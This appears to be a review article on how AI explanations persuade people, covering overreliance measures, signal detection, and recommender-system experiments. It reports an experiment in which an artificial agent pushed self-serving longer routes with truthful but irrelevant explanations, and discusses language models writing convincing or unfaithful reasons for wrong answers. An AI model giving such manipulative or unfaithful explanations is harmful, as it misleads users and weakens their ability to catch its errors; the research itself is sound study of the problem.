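# Convincing AI explanations and the risk of accepting wrong answers

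## Convincing, correct and faithful explanations

Many AI systems now give reasons with their answers. A program that sorts photographs of skin may describe the outline of a mole, and an online shop may say why it recommends a pair of shoes. Researchers call such a reason an *explanation* or *rationale*, whether or not it reflects how the system produced its output. In the 1970s, the medical program MYCIN could already list the hand-written rules behind a diagnosis. Language models now write fluent explanations for almost anything, and people act on them.

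*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer model that mislabelled a photograph of a dysplastic nevus, an irregular-looking but harmless mole, as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A language model then gave a reason for the label: "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Doctors do look for asymmetry when they suspect melanoma, but a dysplastic nevus can be asymmetrical too, and a person without medical training is unlikely to know that. They could compare the explanation with the photograph and find that it seems to fit, but this would give them little help in telling the two diagnoses apart.

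### Systems and forms of explanation

The wrong label came from a *classifier*, a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories and usually gives a confidence score. A *recommender system* picks items, such as films or products, that a particular user may want. A *large language model* learns from a very large body of text to continue a passage piece by piece, so it can produce an answer, a reason for an answer, or both. Any of these systems can also give a *bare prediction*, an answer without an explanation, which experiments usually use as the comparison condition.

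A *feature attribution* shows which parts of the input counted most. For an image, it is typically a heat map laid over the picture; for a loan application, it is a bar chart of features such as income and debts. SHAP, a widely used method, calculates how much the output changes when a feature is added to each possible combination of the other features, then averages the changes. There are usually too many combinations to compute, so programs approximate the average. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that different features can therefore come out as important in two runs on the same case with different random seeds.

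Other systems explain by example, showing similar past cases. In the skin study, the program retrieved images with the same label as the prediction, so a wrong melanoma label came with pictures of real melanomas. A *natural-language explanation* gives the reason in ordinary sentences. A language model now usually writes it, and sometimes the same model gave the answer. In the mole example, a separate model wrote a justification after receiving the classifier's output.

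### Four properties that can come apart

An explanation can have some of the following four properties without the others. The output it explains may be correct, and the statements in it may be true. It may also have *faithfulness*, meaning that it accurately describes the process that produced the output. The fourth property is *convincingness*, which is how far the explanation moves people to act on the output, whether or not the output is correct.

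Correctness and faithfulness are the easiest of the three to confuse. Martens and colleagues separate two questions that a rejected loan applicant might ask: why the system refused the credit, and why the applicant is not creditworthy. A faithful explanation answers the first. An explanation can include a true statement about the applicant's finances that played no part in the decision. In one of their examples, the explanation mentions employment stability even though the model doesn't use it.

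Convincingness also differs from *plausibility*, which is how reasonable an explanation seems to the reader. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), a paper on language models, defines a plausible explanation as one "coherent with human reasoning and understanding". Convincingness shows in what the reader does next, so an explanation can be plausible without being convincing. For example, a shopper may find the case for a pair of shoes reasonable and still not buy them.

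The cases below show how the properties can separate. The loan and blue-patch cases are hypothetical.

| Case | Output | Statements | Faithful? | Convincing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier labels a harmless mole melanoma; the text points to its uneven halves | Wrong | Roughly true | Unknown | Yes, to many laypeople |
| A navigation agent recommends a slower route; the text discusses distance, topography and traffic signals | Wrong | True | No | Often |
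| A model refuses a loan to someone who would have defaulted; the text mentions frequent job changes, which the model ignores | Correct | True | No | Probably |
| A classifier labels a photograph of a horse "horse"; the heat map marks a copyright tag | Correct | True | Yes | No |
| A classifier labels a melanoma correctly; the text mentions a blue patch that is not there | Correct | False | Unlikely | Only to someone who does not look |

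The route case, in which a true explanation convinces people of a wrong answer, comes from an experiment by Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) in *Rethinking Explainable AI*. They showed 50 people maps with several routes and their travel times and let them choose. An artificial agent then recommended a route that served its own interests and was typically longer. One agent gave a long, entirely truthful explanation that discussed directness, topography and the synchronisation of traffic lights, none of which bore on which route was best. People switched in more than 43% of cases. When a plain table made a wrong recommendation without an explicit explanation, they switched in 10.7% of cases. The table also ranked the routes by speed, however, so the missing explanation may not account for the whole gap. Checking each sentence for accuracy would not have protected anyone here, because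 the fault lay in the choice of what to mention.

An explanation can be faithful without being convincing. One real image classifier had learned to rely on a copyright tag that happened to appear in pictures of horses. A heat map that marks the tag is faithful but should convince nobody. It is useful because it shows viewers that they can't count on the classifier's next label, even though this one is right.

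The *acceptance rate* is the share of cases in which a person's final decision matches the AI's answer. *Overreliance* is accepting wrong answers. *Discrimination* is the ability to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose a person accepts 80 of 100 right answers and 50 of 100 wrong ones. With explanations, these figures rise to 90 and 60. The explanations are convincing, since acceptance has gone up, but they haven't improved discrimination. The gap between the two acceptance rates is still 30 points, and the person now accepts ten more wrong answers.

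### A reason for either answer

A language model can write a convincing reason for a wrong answer. Its training rewards plausible continuations of the preceding text, and if that text gives the answer as "couch", an argument for "couch" is a plausible continuation. The training data contain arguments on most sides of most questions. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, a paper about models that account for human choices, describes a predictor followed by a persuasive narrator, where one process settles the answer and another makes it sound reasoned. Even when a single model does both, the reasoning it writes out may omit what drove its answer. Wang also cites research in which people did something similar. Experimenters secretly altered the outcome of people's choices, and the people gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made.

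Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested this with common-sense questions in *Arguments that Alter Minds*. They took 100 multiple-choice questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge, and picked the correct answer and one wrong answer for each. The language model GPT-4o then wrote one argument for and one against each of these answers. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was the bedroom. The argument for this answer described a bedroom as private and quiet, while the argument against it described a bedroom as a space that many people share. Neither argument added evidence about the person in the question.

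Human raters scored how likely each answer was on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Arguments for wrong answers raised those answers' average score by a little under half a point. Arguments against correct answers had a larger effect, lowering the average by 1.39 points on the social questions and 1.08 on the general ones. On the social questions, correct answers with an argument against them averaged 2.72, below the 2.81 average for wrong answers with an argument for them. Even arguments for correct answers lowered those answers' scores slightly. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious makes people wonder why it needs a defence.

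The raters scored single answers rather than making decisions, and the scores without arguments came from an earlier study with different raters. The answers to common-sense questions can also depend on unusual circumstances, so the raters were not always wrong to change their scores. Still, ordinary people are as expert as anyone on these questions, and a single model could shift their judgement in either direction when asked to.

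How much a good-sounding reason says about correctness depends on how often wrong answers come with one. In the terms of probability theory,

odds of being right after seeing the reason = odds before × (chance of a good-sounding reason if right ÷ chance of one if wrong).

If a system is right 80% of the time and gives good-sounding reasons for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, seeing such a reason should raise a reader's confidence in an answer from 80% to only about 81%. If it gave good-sounding reasons for only 30% of its wrong answers, the reader's confidence could rise to about 93%. A good reason from a person is often about as informative as in the second example, because most of us find it hard to argue well for a falsehood on a subject we know. An AI system that writes fluently and can argue any side has much less of that difficulty.

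*ZARA* (2023), a paper on small language models that answer and explain together, starts from the expectation that plausible reasons should be much harder to produce for wrong answers than for right ones. It also gives an example where this fails, a sensible-sounding case for "couch" when the answer was "bed". The expectation seems most likely to hold when the reader can test the reason. If a model solves 2x + 5 = 15 and shows its steps, anyone who remembers school algebra can catch a wrong answer by putting it back into the equation. A layperson has no similar way to test an explanation based on the uneven halves of a mole.

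### Arguments and cues

Whether a reason persuades someone depends on the reader as well as the text. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) sets out an influential account of when people weigh arguments. *Elaboration* means careful thought about the arguments in a message. It takes motivation, for instance because the outcome affects the person, and ability, which includes relevant knowledge and freedom from distraction. When both are high, people judge the message mainly on its merits (the central route to persuasion). When either is low, they rely more on simple cues, such as the standing of the source or the number of arguments (the peripheral route). In the model, elaboration is a matter of degree, so most real judgements mix the two routes.

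*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) found that students responded mainly to the quality of the arguments when a proposal might affect them, and more to its source when it would not. In the experiment, 145 students at the University of Missouri heard a recording that called for a compulsory final exam. Some believed the exam might be introduced the following year, and others believed it would be introduced in ten years, long after they had left. The recording gave either strong arguments based on statistics or weak ones based on opinion and anecdote. The researchers attributed it either to a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school. The groups were small, with about 18 students in each of the eight conditions, and the interaction between source and involvement only just reached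 statistical significance.

That experiment varied motivation. A person worried about a mole is motivated but lacks the ability to judge an explanation well. Petty and Cacioppo argue that people who badly want to judge a message well, but cannot, may have to rely on cues such as the credibility of the source. In an AI explanation, a confident tone or a run of medical terms could be such a cue. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article on the skin study, quotes the study's lead author making a similar point. An expert can check an explanation against existing knowledge, but for a less experienced user it "may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

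### The photocopier experiment

The best-known evidence that people respond to the mere form of a reason comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). Experimenters at the City University of New York asked 120 people who were about to use a photocopier to let them go first. Some requests gave no reason, some ended "because I'm in a rush", and some ended "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. Langer and colleagues called the last kind of reason *placebic*, after the placebo. A *placebic explanation* is text in the form of a reason that gives no information. The experimenters had either 5 or 20 pages to copy. The favour counted as small if the other person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and as large if that person had fewer.

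| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 people | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when it was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script, agreeing to small favours when given any reason, until a favour is large enough to make them think about the request.

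Popular accounts usually leave out the results for large favours and report that the word "because" works by itself. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a blog post by a statistician, reanalyses the data. Across both sizes of favour, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one, so the real reason did better. The result for small favours rests on a difference of five people, since 14 out of 15 agreed with the empty reason and 9 out of 15 without a reason. The evidence that the empty reason works only for small favours is even weaker, because the estimated difference between the two effects is 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 19. Another weakness is that the size of the favour depended partly on how many pages people had brought with them, which the experimenters did not control.

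In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication with different wording and conditions, Folkes found that people at copying machines did pay attention to the reason they were given. They agreed less often when the asker did not want to wait than when the asker felt sick. Two further studies, of 42 and 96 people, also did not reproduce the original result. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a more modest claim than the one that made the experiment famous.

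An AI would be giving a similarly empty reason if it wrote that a mole is probably a melanoma because it has features of melanoma. The photocopier experiment gives some reason to expect people to accept such an explanation when little is at stake, and weaker reason to expect them to reject it when the stakes are higher. People at the copier could tell from the stack of pages how much agreeing would delay them, but a patient who accepts a wrong diagnosis usually discovers the harm later.

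## How convincingness is measured from what people do

In the photocopier experiment, Langer and colleagues counted how many people let the experimenter go first, rather than asking them how good the reason sounded. Researchers can study AI explanations in the same way, by showing some people the AI's answer with an explanation and others the answer alone, then comparing what the two groups do. The difference is a measure of how convincing the explanation was. But researchers do not agree on which behaviour to count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies and lists formulas for ten behavioural measures.

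### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The acceptance rate, which many papers call the agreement fraction, can be calculated from just the AI's answers and people's final answers. But people who agree with the AI might have reached the same answer alone. If someone's unaided answers would match the AI's in 70% of cases and their final answers match in 80%, the AI accounts for only ten of those 80 points. Comparing a group that saw explanations with one that did not corrects the averages for this, but it doesn't show in which cases the explanation changed someone's mind.

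Experimenters ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's, and again afterwards. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people's view of their own competence affects their use of AI, measures appropriate reliance only from initial disagreements, because people who agreed with the AI from the start may not have relied on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four outcomes of such a disagreement, in which the person either switches or stays and is either correct or incorrect to do so. Switching is correct if the AI is right, and staying is correct if it is wrong. Researchers often report how often people switched when the AI was right and how often they stayed when it was wrong.

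These measures leave out cases where the person and the AI start with the same wrong answer. A good-sounding explanation can do harm in those cases too, by confirming a mistake the person might have caught on a second look.

For numerical estimates, researchers can use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |AI's estimate − first estimate|

Suppose a person values a house at £200,000, sees an AI estimate of £300,000 and settles on £250,000. The weight is 0.5 because the person moved halfway to the AI's estimate. This captures partial persuasion, which a yes-or-no measure misses. The weight is undefined when the person's first estimate equals the AI's. The formula also ignores direction, so a person who moved away from the advice to £150,000 would score 0.5 too. A high weight may reflect either good or bad advice.

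Overreliance figures from two papers can't be compared without checking their denominators, because studies may define the term differently. Imagine a two-option task in which an AI gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. A person's first answer matches 8 of the wrong ones and differs from the other 12. The person then keeps the 8 matching answers and switches to the AI's answer in 6 of the 12 disagreements, accepting 14 wrong answers in total. Overreliance here means the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person accepts, which is 70% (14 of 20). *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only the wrong answers that the person initially disagreed with, which gives 50% (6 of 12). The formula that Raees and Papangelis print divides by every initial disagreement, including those in which the AI was right. If there were 18 of those, the figure would be 20% (6 of 30).

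Online shops and streaming services record clicks, purchases and viewing time. A click takes almost no effort and may show only curiosity, while a purchase costs money and is better evidence that something convinced the buyer. Neither shows whether the item suited the person. Researchers have no correct answer to check a film choice against, so to study overreliance here they need later evidence, such as a returned product or a rating after use.

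### Stated intentions and trust ratings

Some studies ask people what they would do. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares two tools for industrial tasks, a dashboard and a chat interface built on a language model. Only the chat interface uses AI, and the comparison does not depend on separate recommendations that people could accept or reject. The study therefore measures "intended reliance", or how willing participants say they are to rely on the system for later decisions. This is a reasonable substitute when there is no single act to count, but people may not do what they say they will.

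Trust ratings are further removed from action. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as an attitude to a whole system that develops over time, and reliance as what someone does with its recommendations. People may follow a system they distrust because they are short of time, or overrule one they trust because they are experts and confident in their own judgment.

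Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested how far proxy tasks can mislead researchers. A *proxy task* stands in for the real decision, usually by having people guess what the AI will answer. In the first experiment, 183 people saw 24 photographs of meals with their true fat content, and guessed whether a simulated AI would put the fat above a given percentage. The explanation was four pictures of meals that the AI treated as similar in one half of the session, and a list of the ingredients it had recognised in the other. In the second experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Some had no AI, some saw only its recommendation, and 65 saw recommendations with both kinds of explanation.

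People preferred different explanations in the two experiments. In the proxy task, 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals. In the real task, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more. But Buçinca and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% of the time with similar meals. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the pictures of other meals gave people a way to notice the error. A designer who relied on the trust ratings would have chosen the explanation that led people to accept more wrong answers.

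Buçinca and colleagues think the proxy task changed people's preferences because nobody can guess the AI's answer without studying the explanation. When people make a real decision, they choose how much attention to give the explanation. In a small follow-up that fits this account, eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Speaking may have made them think harder about the explanations, but such a small and unusual group might also have differed from the online participants for other reasons.

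Professionals' opinions of explanations can also differ from how they act on them. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype that suggests changes to a hospital ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off when a shift has too many staff. Sixteen hospital staff, twelve of them ward managers or assistant managers, used one version with short explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and one without. In interviews, eleven called the explanations meaningful and useful, and several said they were more willing to act on the advice because of them. But on average, the sixteen participants accepted 4.50 of six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 of six without. Their confidence in their decisions (5.75 and 5.69 on a seven-point scale) and their questionnaire scores for trust also hardly differed.

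The participants wore eye-tracking glasses. With explanations, the median share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that people took the explanations as reassurance and checked the plan less, much as people at the photocopier accepted an empty reason. The eye movements are weak evidence for this, because the version with explanations had more text to read beside the advice. It is also odd that acceptance did not rise if the explanations reassured people.

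Acceptance may have stayed the same for several reasons. Three participants missed the explanations entirely. People already accepted about three-quarters of the suggestions without explanations. With only 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a change of half a suggestion. The participants also thought aloud, which may have made them more careful than they would be at work. Still, the study shows that praise for explanations in an interview is poor evidence that they changed anyone's decisions.

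### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Rollwagen and colleagues counted accepted suggestions without sorting them into good and bad ones, so even a large rise in acceptance would not have shown whether the explanations led to better shift plans. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that final accuracy can differ widely even when the AI's accuracy and the acceptance rate stay the same. Suppose an AI is right in two out of three cases and a person accepts its answer in two out of three. Final accuracy is 100% if the person rejects the wrong answer, but 33.3% if they reject one of the right answers, because they then also accept the wrong one.

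To calculate accuracy, researchers need to know how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Let *p* be the share of the AI's answers that are right, *R* the share of right answers that people accept, and *W* the share of wrong answers that they accept. In a two-option task, a person can reach the correct decision by accepting a right answer, which happens in p × R of all cases. The person can also reach it by rejecting a wrong answer, which leaves only the correct option. That happens in (1 − p) × (1 − W) of all cases. Adding the two gives

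accuracy = p·R + (1 − p)(1 − W).

With more than two options, a person who rejects a wrong answer may still pick another wrong one, so the second term must also include the chance that they then pick the correct option.

In the invented example below, the AI is right 80% of the time (p = 0.8), and an explanation makes people accept more of its answers, both right and wrong.

| | Bare prediction | With explanation |
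|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (R) | 85% | 93% |
| Wrong answers accepted (W) | 60% | 80% |
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 90.4% |
| Accuracy | 76% | 78.4% |
| Cases in which people accept an error | 12% | 16% |
| Cases in which people reject a right answer | 12% | 5.6% |

The explanation raises accuracy by 2.4 points, but people also accept a third more errors. Accuracy goes up because right answers are four times as common as wrong ones, so a small gain in R outweighs a much larger rise in W. In general, an explanation raises accuracy only if

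p × (gain in R) > (1 − p) × (gain in W).

Here the left side is 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064 and the right side is 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04. The two sides would be equal if the AI were right about 71% of the time. If the AI were right 60% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would lower accuracy from 67% to 63.8%. An explanation that has the same effect on people's behaviour can therefore raise accuracy with one AI and lower it with another.

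Accuracy also gives equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. In the example, the explanation prevents 6.4 rejections of right answers per 100 cases but adds 4 acceptances of wrong ones. It does net harm if accepting a wrong answer is more than 1.6 times as bad as rejecting a right one (6.4 ÷ 4). For a patient, believing an AI that wrongly calls a melanoma harmless may be far more than 1.6 times as bad as making an unnecessary visit to a doctor.

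Schoeffer and colleagues warn that accuracy can rise just because people accept more of the AI's answers. In the example, accepting every answer would give 80% accuracy, which is higher than the person achieves with or without the explanation. But someone who accepts every answer catches no errors, and catching errors is usually the reason for keeping a human in the decision.

### Measuring discrimination

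Signal detection theory, a set of methods for studying how people tell a signal from noise, offers a way to separate discrimination from mere willingness to accept. It assumes that every answer gives the person some impression of being right, which may be weak or strong. Right answers tend to give stronger impressions, but the two ranges overlap. The person accepts any answer whose impression is above a certain threshold. If the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, the distance between the centres of the curves is

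d′ = z(R) − z(W),

where z turns a share into a number of standard deviations (z is 0 for 50% and about 1 for 84%). A d′ of zero means that the person accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones. Lowering the threshold raises both R and W but leaves d′ unchanged.

In the example, d′ falls from about 0.78 to 0.63, so people are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones even though they make more correct decisions. Most of the harm comes from the lower threshold. If d′ had stayed at 0.78 while R rose to 93%, W would still have risen from 60% to about 76%. Poorer discrimination accounts for the remaining four points of the increase.

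The simple gap between R and W also shrinks here, from 25 points to 13, but the gap and d′ do not always change together. When both acceptance rates rose by ten points in the earlier example, to 90% and 60%, the gap stayed the same, but d′ would have risen from 0.84 to 1.03. This is because a given change in percentage points equals more standard deviations near the ends of the scale than near the middle. If researchers report both R and W, readers can calculate either measure.

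In the meal experiment, the simulated AI was right 75% of the time. With similar meals, people accepted 78% of its right answers and 37% of its wrong ones. With ingredient lists, they accepted 81% and 52%. The formula gives almost the same overall accuracy for both, about 74% and 73%, but the d′ values differ more clearly, at roughly 1.10 and 0.83. These d′ values are approximate because they come from averages over many people.

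*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested an AI assistant for checking facts and found a similar pattern. Some forms of assistance helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve. Showing people only the evidence, alongside search results, avoided this. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on items where the AI was right and did not change significantly on items where it was wrong (61.5% and 64.0%).

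Accuracy and d′ don't show how well a person could have done with the information available. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who knows both the person's first answer and the AI's, and always follows whichever is more likely to be right. It divides the shortfall into *reliance loss*, from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and *discrimination loss*, from following it in the wrong cases, given how often they follow it.

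Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. The main analysis probably overstates what an ideal decision-maker could achieve, because it fits that ideal to the answers already collected, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions. If those conclusions are right, telling participants to trust the AI less would have improved their performance little, and they needed help seeing which answers to doubt.

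### Long series of trials and other artificial conditions

Most of these measures come from experiments in which people make many decisions in a row, often 20 to 50. Participants may get tired and start agreeing with the AI to finish sooner, which would make overreliance look more common than it is in ordinary use. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, tested for this effect with 47 people who read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options. The AI made exactly one mistake in every block of five biographies, and the blocks came in random order, so researchers could track overreliance over time. Some participants did all the blocks in one session, while others took a break of at least an hour between blocks.

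In the single-session groups, the fitted trend in overreliance rose from about 47% in the first block to about 60% in the last, while the time participants spent on each biography fell from roughly 24 seconds to about 10. The experiment does not establish the cause. Fatigue would produce both changes, but in the analysis by block, overreliance was higher in the groups with short sessions. Those participants complained about having so many sessions, so the breaks may not have made the work less tiresome. People may also come to trust an AI as they use it, however the sessions are arranged, in which case the same rise would happen outside the laboratory.

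Fatigue may affect people differently depending on whether they see explanations. If so, it could distort the difference in overreliance between the groups as well as inflate the overall level. In the short-session groups, overreliance rose over the series with explanations and fell slightly without them. With so few participants, that difference could easily be noise, but it is a reason to report results by position in the series as well as the overall average.

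Another common procedure may have the opposite effect, making overreliance look lower than it is in practice. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. This makes people think about the problem first, and they may be reluctant to abandon their answer. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions have no such step, because the AI's recommendation is there from the start.

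The participants and the tasks differ from real use as well. Twenty of the 22 studies used laypeople or paid online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Participants lose nothing if they misjudge the fat in a photographed meal, so they have little reason to check the AI's answer. Most of the studies also cover only one brief session, so they can't show what people do after weeks of using a system whose mistakes they have learned to recognise.

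The AI's accuracy can distort the results too. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that always following it was close to the best possible strategy. Someone who did so would have an overreliance of 100%, because they would accept every wrong answer, but they would gain little by rejecting answers unless they had a better way to tell which were wrong.

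## Recommender systems: whether explanations make people buy, click or watch

Online shops and streaming services can test explanations on real choices, sometimes with millions of people. A choice of film or product has no correct answer, so researchers have looked for other ways to tell whether an explanation helps people choose well or only persuades them to take the item.

### Seven aims that can conflict

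Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, list seven aims that such an explanation can serve.

| Aim | What the explanation should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works |
| Scrutability | Let people tell the system that it has made a mistake |
| Trust | Give people more confidence in the system |
| Effectiveness | Help people choose well |
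| Persuasiveness | Get people to try or buy the item |
| Efficiency | Help people choose faster |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use |

An explanation may serve one of these aims and fail at another. "Customers who bought this item also bought" shows shoppers roughly how the shop picked a product but does not describe the product. "It is a funny comedy" can help someone decide whether to watch a film, even if the system picked the film only because people with similar tastes had liked it.

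In a shop or on a streaming service, a convincing explanation is a persuasive one, meaning it leads people to buy, click on or watch the recommended item. An explanation is effective if it helps people choose items they are still glad of afterwards. Persuasiveness and effectiveness conflict when a person would be better off without the item. For example, if an explanation mentions that a film is slow and violent, and someone who dislikes such films skips it, the explanation was effective but not persuasive.

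Tintarev and Masthoff found that several studies of effectiveness had measured something else. Counting accepted recommendations, for example, usually measures persuasiveness. Some researchers asked people who had not yet seen a film whether an explanation helped them judge how much they would like it. These people could only give their impression of the explanation, which may have been favourable just because the explanation was persuasive.

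### Rating an item before and after trying it

The usual test of effectiveness comes from Bilgic and Mooney's *Explaining Recommendations* (2005). A person reads the explanation and rates how much they expect to like the item, then tries the item and rates it again. The measure is

difference = rating from the explanation − rating after trying the item.

The difference is positive when the person expected too much and negative when they expected too little. The table below gives an invented example of the ratings, from 1 to 7, that a viewer would give four films after reading glowing explanations and after reading plain ones.

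| Film | After watching | From glowing explanation | Difference | From plain explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | +3 | 4 | +1 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| C | 4 | 6 | +2 | 3 | −1 |
| D | 5 | 6 | +1 | 6 | +1 |
| Average | 4.5 | 6 | +1.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

If the viewer watches every film with an expected rating of at least 5, the glowing explanations lead to four viewings and the plain ones to two. The two extra films are A and C, which the viewer rates 3 and 4 after watching them. A streaming service that counted only viewings would choose the glowing explanations, although the viewer gains little or nothing from the extra films.

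The plain explanations were off by one point every time, but the errors cancelled, so the average difference was zero. Tintarev and Masthoff therefore also average the sizes of the differences, ignoring their signs, which gives 1.5 for the glowing explanations and 1 for the plain ones. The signs still matter, because overrating leads people to choose things they will not like, while underrating leads them to miss things they would have liked. Tintarev and Masthoff had earlier found that people considered overrating less helpful than underrating, and minded it more for expensive products.

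The unsigned average is also flawed because it can favor explanations that leave people undecided. Someone who gives every film a 4 can be at most three points out, while someone who gives a 7 can be six points out. Vague praise can also look accurate if nearly all the items are good. For these reasons, Tintarev and Masthoff recommend publishing the spread of the ratings along with the result.

### Early experiments with films, books and cameras

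Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl's *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000) compared many ways of explaining film recommendations. *Collaborative filtering* means recommending what people with similar past ratings have liked. The most persuasive display was a bar chart that grouped those people's ratings of the film. Mentioning a favourite actor was also strongly persuasive, though its effect varied widely between people. The study measured how persuasive the displays were, not whether they led people to films they would enjoy.

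Bilgic and Mooney added that test, using books. Their participants rated a book again after reading online reviews, which stood in for reading the book itself. A bar chart with mostly good ratings, similar to the display that had been most persuasive, tended to make people rate the book higher at first than they did after reading the reviews.

Tintarev and Masthoff expected explanations to be more effective if they mentioned the features that mattered to each person. In four experiments, mostly with university students and staff, they compared three kinds of explanation. The first gave general information, such as whether a film was on a list of the top 100. The second described features such as the genre and director, regardless of the person's tastes. The third chose features to suit the person, so someone who cared most about actors would read that a favourite actor was in the film. The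 researchers selected the items at random, which let them test the explanations on items people would dislike as well as ones they would like.

In the first three experiments, participants read Amazon reviews instead of trying the item. In the fourth, they watched short films. The table shows the average gap between the two ratings on a seven-point scale, so lower is better.

| Experiment | General information | Features not chosen for the person | Features chosen for the person |
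|---|---|---|---|
| Films, 46 people | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.40 |
| Films again, 33 people | Left out | 0.96 | 1.33 |
| Cameras, 47 people | 1.77 | 1.14 | 1.88 |
| Short films, 48 people | 1.09 | 1.78 | 1.69 |

Personalised explanations were never the most effective, though the differences in the first two experiments were not statistically significant. Yet people liked them, and in each of the first three experiments gave them a higher average rating than the other explanations.

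In the camera experiment, 1.6% of the first ratings were missing when the explanation listed the three features a person cared about most, compared with 16.7% when everyone read about price, brand and type. The personalised explanations helped people form an opinion, but those opinions were less accurate. Part of the gap in accuracy may be an artefact, because the average excluded people who said they had no opinion, and they might have guessed badly.

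The personalised explanations did not oversell the cameras. The average first rating was about 3.9 with all three kinds of explanation, and it rose after people read the reviews, almost nine in ten of which were good. So the experiment shows that people can prefer an explanation that helps them less, but not that the explanations persuaded them. Participants were also less gullible than Tintarev and Masthoff had expected. The general information about the cameras was a bar chart of review scores, and several people distrusted charts with hardly any bad reviews, including one who wrote that "there has to be some opposers".

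With the short films, the general information seemed to work best, but 28.9% of the first ratings in that group were missing, and many of the rest were in the middle of the scale, where large errors are impossible. The choice of films may also have made the personalised explanations less effective. Many of the films were animations, and participants often did not recognise the names of the voice actors. All three kinds of explanation still gave people more information than a title. Participants declined to rate 35.6% of the films from the title alone, but only 15.9% after reading an explanation.

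### Reasons written by language models

*Persuasive explanations for recommender systems* (Rahman, Siemon and Ruotsalo, 2026) examines how explanations can influence users' choices. Language models have made this question more pressing because a service that once had to fill in a template can now give every user a different reason in fluent prose.

Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2026), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, tested such explanations on 759 people in the United States. Participants went through a list of films and picked those they had seen, and GPT-4 Turbo based its recommendations on them. One group saw no explanation, and another saw a generic one, which described *Interstellar* as "like a space burrito packed with sci-fi goodness". A third group saw a *contextualised* explanation, which compared the new film with ones the person had watched, such as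 *Inception* and *Gladiator*. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to watch the film.

Average willingness to watch a film was 4.61 without an explanation, 4.36 with a generic one and 4.85 with a contextualised one. Generic explanations appear to have made people less willing, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that allowed for most people having rated several films. The increase from contextualised explanations remained significant in the same analysis, at a little over a quarter of a point.

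The contextualised explanations had a larger effect on a combined score for trust, transparency and the ability to give feedback, which rose from 4.94 to 5.38. The explanations may not have warranted that increase, because the system knew which films people had seen but not whether they had liked them. A comparison with *Gladiator* could therefore appeal to a preference that the person did not have. Feng and colleagues warn that this could reduce trust over time.

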